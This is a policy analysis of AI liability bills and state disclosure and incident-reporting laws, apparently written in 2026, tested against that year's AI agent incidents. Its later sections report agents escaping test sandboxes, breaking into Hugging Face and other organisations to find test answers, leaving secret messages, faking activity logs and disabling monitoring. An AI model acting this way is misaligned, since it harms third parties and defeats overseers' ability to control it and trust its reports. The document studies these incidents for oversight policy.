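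Illinois SB 3444 is another state proposal to protect developers from suits if they meet certain conditions. Such conditional protection undermines one of the main benefits of disclosure. If a developer receives immunity for publishing its test results, victims cannot use them to win damages, and the results can influence only customers, investors, regulators and rival developers.

A safe harbour is also worth little to a developer that expects to lose few lawsuits. A developer will accept $100 million worth of audits to avoid misuse suits that it expects to cost $2.5 billion, but not to avoid suits that it expects to cost $50 million. Bills that widen liability could therefore make voluntary certification more attractive, although supporters of the two policies are often on opposite sides.

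| Proposal | Chance of having to pay | Sum payable |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Higher | Higher, through penalties and affiliated companies |
| AI LEAD Act | Higher | Higher where user agreements now limit damages |
| CLAIM Act draft | Higher for harm to third parties | Unclear |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Higher for hacking by agents | Little change, but adds criminal penalties |
| RISE Act | Lower for professional tools | No change |
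| Ball's scheme | Lower for misuse by others | No change |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | Lower for certified developers | No change |
| SB 3444 | Lower for developers that qualify | Unclear |

The bills mainly change how likely a developer is to have to pay damages. They leave largely unsolved the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets, so they would need to be combined with insurance or collateral to deter the worst accidents.

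### The dispute over expanding tort liability

Weil's main argument for liability is that it does not require officials to know how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to choose its rules in advance, while experts disagree about whether the risks are negligible or existential, so the rules may turn out to be wastefully strict or too loose to work. Under liability, a developer pays for the harm that occurs, so it pays little if the risks are small and has reason to find the cheapest way of reducing them if they are large.

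Weil prefers strict liability because courts ask narrow questions about negligence. After a driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have been safer. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

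Liability, however, deters developers only if they foresee the harm. Suppose that cutting corners adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion accident, but the developer believes that it adds a tenth of a point. If the developer has an even chance of having to pay, it will act as if L were 0.25 instead of 2.5. Experience corrects this mistake for common accidents, but it cannot do so for a catastrophe that has never happened unless courts penalise near misses, as Weil has proposed.

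Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, disagrees with Weil about what uncertainty implies. According to Weil, Frazier thinks that norms for AI are too new for courts to apply tort law well, that judges lack the expertise, and that different rules in different states would hold back innovation and disadvantage small developers. He supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

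Weil replies that strict liability gives companies nothing to comply with, so they cannot face fifty sets of requirements. That is mostly right about safety practices, but payments for the same accident could still differ greatly between states. Haykel reports that in five jurisdictions a victim who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. If a user carelessly gave an AI agent access to a bank account and was half to blame for a loss of $1 million, the user would recover $500,000 in 35 states and nothing in 14 others and the District of Columbia. South Dakota has its own rule. A federal standard could remove these differences without removing liability, and Weil accepts that there is a case for one.

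The concern about small developers depends partly on how a bill is drafted. SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, whereas the AI LEAD Act's definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes or helps to make decisions. A lawsuit that cost $5 million to defend would consume 10% of the yearly revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million, but only 0.01% for a developer that earned $50 billion. A revenue threshold would spare small developers this burden, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

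Ball doubts that developers should be liable for misuse at all. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would blame a power company for what a criminal did with electricity. He argues that AI will be at least as fundamental as these services, and that intelligence plays a part in everything people do, so almost any harm could seem foreseeable to a company that sells intelligence.

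The comparison between AI developers and providers of technologies such as electricity is weaker than it first appears. Ball acknowledges that many of these providers are among the most heavily regulated companies in America, which AI developers so far are not. A developer also has more control over misuse than a power company does. Ball lists safeguards for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility, including monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to manipulate. SB 1047 also would not have made developers responsible for everything people did with their models, since it covered extreme harms and excluded those that depended on information already available elsewhere.

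Ball's practical objections are stronger. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with roughly 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to find any. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could delay American AI development by months while China continued. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. A Chinese start-up built its agent, Manus, partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, whether or not it was to blame.

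Not all of these costs weaken deterrence. A developer that pays $100 million has the same reason to be careful whether victims receive $50 million of it or $85 million. Inconsistent awards do not necessarily reduce L either. Suppose that a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion accident, a careless one has a 2% chance, and courts decide who wins by tossing a coin. The careful developer expects to pay $2.5 billion and the careless one $5 billion, so L is still 2.5. But suits over other companies' mistakes cost the careful developer as much as the careless one, so they discourage AI development without making it safer.

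Weil thinks fears for innovation are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, it will still attract investment after developers pay for the harm it does. This is persuasive if developers can collect most of the value they create. But a developer that publishes its models freely would pay for the harm and receive little of the benefit. Ball adds that such a developer can never protect a published model as well as one it keeps on its own computers, so courts might always find the developer negligent. For these developers, a narrower rule or a subsidy would be easier to defend than full liability.

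The two sides disagree less about catastrophes than their proposals suggest. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball argues that liability alone gives managers only a weak incentive to prevent extreme accidents, because they tend to put such large costs out of mind. He suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's as a possible remedy. This is consistent with the judgment-proof problem and with Weil's support for compulsory insurance.

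For ordinary harms, Ball suggests in the same essay that AI systems could negotiate contracts between developers and business customers that settle in advance who pays for what. In return, the developer would be immune from tort suits. A reader objected in a comment that an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. Ball allows for terms that compensate third parties, but neither side would have much reason to make them generous.

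### Who organises for and against these bills

If a liability bill cost each of five developers $1 billion and spared each of 300 million people an expected loss of $30, the public would gain $9 billion and the developers would lose $5 billion. Each developer would have good reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to a legislator over $30. Most of the people who would benefit do not know it, because the accident that would injure them has not happened.

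SB 1047 fits this pattern, since its opponents were large companies and a chamber of commerce, and the disasters it aimed to prevent had no victims who could testify. The politics of the AI LEAD Act were different because of the chatbot deaths. Parents of teenagers who had died testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing where Durbin previewed the bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The American Association for Justice also supports the bill. It represents trial lawyers and is itself an organised group with money at stake.

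Victims can therefore get bills introduced, but these tend to address the harms they suffered. A senator who has listened to a bereaved parent will think first of chatbots and children. Hawley and Murphy's bill is similarly about hacking because the agents had hacked. No equivalent group yet represents people who might die in an engineered pandemic.

Developers do not all have the same interests either. One that already spends heavily on safety could gain from a law that forced its rivals to do so, since its payoff in the table would rise from 0 to 6. This may help explain Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047. Hawley, however, is suspicious of proposals from the industry. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he rejects both an exemption from antitrust law and a role for the companies in writing regulations. Friedman's plan for shared liability includes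 an antitrust exemption.

Developers oppose liability even though, if it ended the race, each would earn $6 billion instead of $3 billion. Strict liability could cancel that gain, because a developer would also have to pay for accidents that happen despite its care. If a careful developer still had a 1.2% chance of causing a $500 billion accident and a 50% chance of having to pay for it, its expected payments would be $3 billion. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, it would owe nothing and keep the $6 billion. Developers that want the race to end therefore have a financial reason to prefer negligence or a safe harbour to strict liability, even if strict liability would protect the public better.

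## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage extreme risks and to follow what they publish. The bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

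### What SB 53 requires

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer can change the framework at any time but must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

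The framework need only cover catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. The chatbot suicides would fall outside the Act because each was a separate incident.

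A developer must also publish a report no later than the day it releases a new model. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers can also black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, if they explain in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

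A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments for internally used models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Separate rules cover reports of serious incidents.

The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A large developer that breaks this rule, fails to publish a required document or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but victims keep any rights they have under other laws.

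Because of the revenue threshold, a start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money but has little revenue does not have to publish a safety framework. It has to include only basic facts in its release report, such as the supported languages and intended uses, and it is exempt from the $1 million penalty. Such a company may have more reason to skimp on safety than an established leader, because it has to catch up and has less to lose.

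### Protection for employees who report dangers

A company's safety staff can tell whether it is following its own framework, which outsiders can rarely do. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing these employees for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their officers and directors every quarter on the reports made through it.

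This part of the Act does allow private suits. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can intervene while the case is under way and can order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

The protection covers only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who works on making models more capable and notices a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. This part of the Act also does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

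### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

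The amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law. They also substituted a $500 million revenue test for the training-cost threshold, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the weaker duties to pressure from the technology industry, though the sponsors wanted stronger ones. The new office may be the most useful difference from California's law if its staff understand the documents developers file.

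Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. A developer with over $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, notes that neither other state has such a requirement. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones. As in the other two states, only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

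| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final text March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Distinctive feature | First of the three laws | Oversight office | Audit |

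The three laws share most of their definitions, so a developer can largely meet them with one set of documents. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Staying out of those states to avoid the rules would therefore be expensive, so the main American competitors face similar duties. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, however, Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging patchwork of state laws.

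### California's register of auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive reported that he signed it together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

The March 2026 text of the bill, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and follow industry standards. It also banned conflicts of interest and made the agency responsible for handling reports of misconduct.

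California now has a register of auditors, but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois will require an audit from 2028, but the published summaries of its law do not mention a state register. Developers could choose a California-registered auditor for the Illinois audit. This would be worth doing if customers or courts gave more weight to the result, but a developer looking for a lenient auditor would have no reason to do it.

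### What the duties are worth in the payoff table

The fines are tiny compared with developers' revenue. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns about $5.7 million an hour, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue, and Illinois's $3 million about half an hour. A developer just above the $500 million threshold earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. A firm in the payoff table gains $2 billion by cutting corners when its rival is careful, and California would have to prove 2,000 violations to cancel that gain. SB 53 does not explain how a court should count violations. If each day of a broken promise counted as a separate violation, a full year would cost at most $365 million, far too little to cancel the gain.

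The evidence that the Act generates could matter much more than the fine. If proof that the developer had broken its framework raised the chance of having to pay damages in the running example from 50% to 51%, L would rise by $50 million, or fifty times the maximum fine. Victims could also argue that a court should presume negligence because the developer had broken a safety law. Several of the families suing OpenAI have made this argument using other statutes, but no court appears to have decided whether SB 53 supports it.

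The ban on false statements is supposed to help rivals believe one another, but a firm that cuts corners has a reason to lie. Whatever the value of L, it earns $5 billion more if its rival is careful than if its rival is careless, so it would like to persuade its rival that both are being careful. The rival knows this and has little reason to trust a firm that says it is careful, since a careless firm would say the same. Even if a fine of $1 million were certain, it would be a five-thousandth of what the lie could be worth.

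An auditor can make the claim more believable. Suppose that L is 2.5, so a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. The firm currently puts that chance at 40%. If an auditor passes every careful developer and catches 80% of careless ones, a clean audit raises the firm's estimate to 77%, so it should be careful. If the auditor catches only 20% of careless developers, a clean audit raises the estimate to 45%, and the firm is still careless. Whether Illinois's rule helps at all therefore depends on the quality of auditors, which is a good argument for a register that can discipline bad ones.

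Rivals also have to learn the result in time. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a 12% annual risk, restraint could last only if each firm discovered a breach within about 13 months. A developer that broke its promises just after one audit might not be audited again for a year, and the auditor would then need time to report.

California's 30-day rule for changes to a framework is much faster. A developer that openly abandons a safeguard must tell the public within a month, so its rivals can respond before it gains much of a lead. This discourages developers from dropping promises, because they must defend the decision publicly and lose some of the advantage of surprise. But the rule does nothing about a developer that secretly ignores its framework without changing it, and catching that requires an auditor or a whistleblower.

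### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Vague promises can protect a developer from SB 53's penalty as well as from lawsuits. A company that promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails, clearly breaks the law if it releases a model without testing it. A company that promises only to consider whatever testing seems appropriate may be able to release an untested model without breaking the law.

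OpenAI faced an accusation of this kind less than six weeks after the law took effect. Its framework required special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

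The exchange suggests that a company can answer an alleged breach by later explaining what an unclear promise meant, which is worrying even if OpenAI was right about its original meaning. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about compliance and does not excuse a failure to comply. But if a framework can reasonably be read two ways, the Attorney General will have trouble proving that the company failed to comply with it.

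The Act limits vagueness somewhat by requiring a framework to address all ten subjects. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each one, and the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. An Illinois auditor would not necessarily help, since a company can easily pass an audit if its promises commit it to very little.

One advantage of the low fine is that it gives developers little reason to write a vague framework, since doing so saves them at most $1 million. The prospect of lawsuits by victims gives them a stronger reason. If California raised the penalty to $1 billion and changed nothing else, it would deter developers from breaking their promises but also give them a strong reason to make those promises too vague to break. A higher fine would work better if the state also required every large developer to run a specified list of tests.

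Vague promises also have drawbacks, because rivals cannot identify and match the safeguards behind them, and business customers may prefer a supplier with clearer commitments. After one year, it is still unclear how far these pressures will offset the legal incentive to be vague.

### The first year of enforcement

Published frameworks are poor evidence that SB 53 changed anything because, according to the Act, the major developers had already made publication an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently. The law also lets a developer meet the release-report duty through a longer document, such as the "system cards" that companies already published with new models. The main change in January 2026 was to the legal consequences of a missing document, a false statement or a broken commitment.

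To enforce SB 53, the California Attorney General's office must be able to read such documents critically. In early 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta was building his office's expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. He does not appear to have brought a case over the Midas Project's allegation.

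California Attorney General Bonta's office became much more active after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the department was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Cheng (2026) reported that Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

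On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, an older statute on dishonest and unlawful business practices. Press accounts do not mention a claim under SB 53, and no court appears to have imposed a penalty under the Act by December.

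Apart from its whistleblower rules, SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, while the older laws offer other remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He plausibly relied on the older laws to seek these remedies, though he may have had other reasons.

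The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the total would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million people and counted each person as a violation by both entities, the total would be $5 billion. A penalty that large would be enough to change the choice in the payoff table if developers expected courts to count that way. A court order to stop or change testing could also hurt a developer more than any likely fine, because the developer would lose time to its rivals.

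The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The two numbers may reflect different definitions of an incident. If the allegation is right, investigators with legal powers learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had published. Bonta's office says that OpenAI still has not answered some of its detailed questions.

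OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The suit could discourage candour if rivals with similar problems and fewer public reports escape attention. But it also gives other developers a reason to check whether what they tell the public matches what they know.

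Under SB 53, only the Attorney General, an elected official, can collect the penalty, which carries a political risk. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, and a future Attorney General might hesitate to endanger that income. Bonta's suit shows that an Attorney General can still act, but he sued after an incident that had already drawn worldwide attention.

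### What remains hidden inside the companies

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they make a model available to others. A model used only inside the company doesn't require a public report, however capable it is. The confidential summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are supposed to fill this gap.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what facts these summaries should contain. Developers also have no standard way of reporting on internal models. One company could send detailed test results and another a few reassuring paragraphs, and the state would find them hard to compare.

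The paper is mainly concerned with models that do sensitive work such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models. A faulty or compromised model in one of these roles could tamper with safety research or plant weaknesses in its successors. Charnock and colleagues propose a long list of facts that developers should disclose, and give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
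- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method

The last of these would be especially useful for telling whether a developer is cutting corners. Human review takes time, so a company in a hurry has reason to reduce it, and nobody outside would notice. If the share fell from 90% to 20% over two quarters, a regulator would have a warning before any accident.

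Developers have volunteered some information of this kind. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test its Mythos Preview model for dangerous behaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. In October 2026 it reported that some internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta then cited this disclosure in his complaint against the company. The chatbot cases raised the same dilemma, that a developer's candour can be used against it.

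A written report is also hard to check. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks, but think its incentive to do so is weak because regulators could later use the written record against it. That seems too optimistic, because the summaries are confidential, the maximum fine is small, and a developer that hides a fast-moving internal project might gain a lead worth billions.

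Outside experts can find problems that a company has missed. A researcher at METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. This arrangement is close to the embedded evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, except that the companies took part voluntarily and could refuse next time.

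California's internal-use summaries would arrive fast enough to sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's example, since three months is well within the 13-month limit, but rivals do not see them. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the Act gives the office no power to fine anyone. The Act expressly allows the office to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with other agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

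Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer publicly revealed a sudden shift of computing power towards internal AI research, its competitors might speed up. They suggest giving such figures only to regulators or trusted evaluators, which fits the conclusion drawn earlier from the race models.

The Office of Emergency Services could publish a short statement each quarter on whether each large developer had submitted an adequate assessment. SB 53 does not require this, and the office would need technical staff to make the statements credible. Illinois's auditors may provide a similar check first. SB 315 closely follows the structure of the California and New York laws, which both require frameworks to cover internal use, so from 2028 an auditor should be able to check at least some of what a developer has promised about its unreleased models.

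## The 2026 AI agent incidents as a test of disclosure

In 2026, several developers lost control of their AI agents, some of which broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents show how soon developers disclose such failures and whether reporting laws make them do so sooner.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | How they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | July 30 | Anthropic disclosed it |
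| An incident involving Google's Gemini | May | September | Google confirmed a press report |
| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | May 11 to July 2 | Early September | Researchers and reporters published it |
| Agents got into an Australian Medicare portal | June | September | The Australian government received a report |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July | July 16 | Hugging Face announced it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21 |

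Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face attack within days because Hugging Face caught it, but they waited months to learn of the other cases. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four researchers exposed the German case after counting 14,666 edits to a wiki by 3,103 agents, which had used it to leave results and hints for one another.

A long delay does not prove that a developer hid what it knew. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured test environments that were supposed to be isolated but had live internet access. A developer that thinks its agents can't reach the internet has little reason to look for victims there. Judging its candour requires knowing when it found out, and the public record of this is fullest for the attack on Hugging Face.

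### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

The behaviour behind the attack had emerged inside OpenAI in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI finally learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026)).

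OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, which was fairly quick. The delay between the first signs in May and the attack in July was more important. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not shorten that delay.

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to investigate. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no further information important to its conclusions. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

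This is good evidence of what the agents did, but the terms of the review excluded most of what OpenAI knew and when. The investigators covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated the problem. For the earlier period, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. The failures OpenAI admits are credible, since it has no reason to invent them, but its account doesn't rule out others.

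METR has since asked for independent investigations with broader access, including permission to run the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

### What counts as a reportable incident

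Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
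- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during a test designed to provoke such deception.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories, and Illinois's law shares most of its definitions with both. The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", but sets no deadline in days.

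| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

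If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's deadline is better than California's because it is shorter and harder to delay. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. It can still gain time by not investigating, because the deadline depends on facts it has actually learned.

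In Europe, a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a two-day limit for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a separate limit for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so an incident can be serious even if it injures nobody. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers should also report related patterns, such as data on near misses. A developer that lacks some facts at first can report what it knows and record the gaps, which leaves it less reason to delay.

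The EU AI Act sets different deadlines for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of how people use them. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists them as 15 days in general, 10 days after a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53

An official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Published accounts mention no death, injury or billion-dollar loss, so the only reporting category that might apply is deception.

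KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The Act's exclusion is narrower than that. It covers deception only during a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring.

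OpenAI could answer that this did not demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the Act does not explain further. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible but not obvious. The state's official also gave that conclusion 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports.

The requirement of death or injury is a more serious weakness. AI agents work on computers, so they will usually damage data, money or services before they hurt anyone physically. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent that causes $900 million of damage but injures nobody. The loss-of-control category does not apply because nobody is hurt, and the damage is too small to count as a catastrophe. The developer has to report the incident only if the agent also deceived it in the way the Act describes.

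A report made after a loss of control has injured someone can help prevent only later accidents. The mine safety rule described earlier, by contrast, requires a company to announce an imminent-danger order whether or not anyone has been hurt.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 through amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still opposed the amended bill. The Chamber of Progress complained that it made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

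A better argument for a high threshold is that officials could receive more reports of harmless test failures than they can handle. One official could review METR's 44 incidents in a year if each took a week, but a rule covering every odd action during a test might produce thousands of reports. A sensible threshold would therefore be unauthorised access to somebody else's system. Hugging Face's case and Anthropic's three breaches would clearly meet it.

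### How the other incidents fare

SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's breaches or the German case either, as Mission Local reported. The Medicare and Gemini incidents would also fall outside it unless they caused physical injury or a catastrophe, or involved the kind of deception the Act describes. New York's law was not yet in force, but because it uses the same definitions, it would have covered the same incidents as SB 53, and its 72-hour reporting deadline would not have applied to the others.

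Europe's broader definition makes more difference. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required developers to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may fall outside it. One possible gap is unreleased models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was the main cause of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If an internal model had acted alone, a developer could argue that the Act did not apply because the model was not on the European market.

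The Medicare case exposes a different gap, because the victim was in Australia and these laws direct reports to authorities in California, New York or Brussels. None of these American laws requires the developer to notify the victim. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company in Hugging Face's position may have to tell the public about an attack while the developer whose agents carried it out does not. OpenAI says it has been notifying the owners of other services its agents misused, but SB 53 did not require it to.

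### Which reports the authorities received

OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic told it about its own breaches, before the incidents became public, according to an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In OpenAI's case, this presumably means before it admitted its role, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

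The Commission also confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the researchers had found the agents' edits. In the "RubyGems" case, the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

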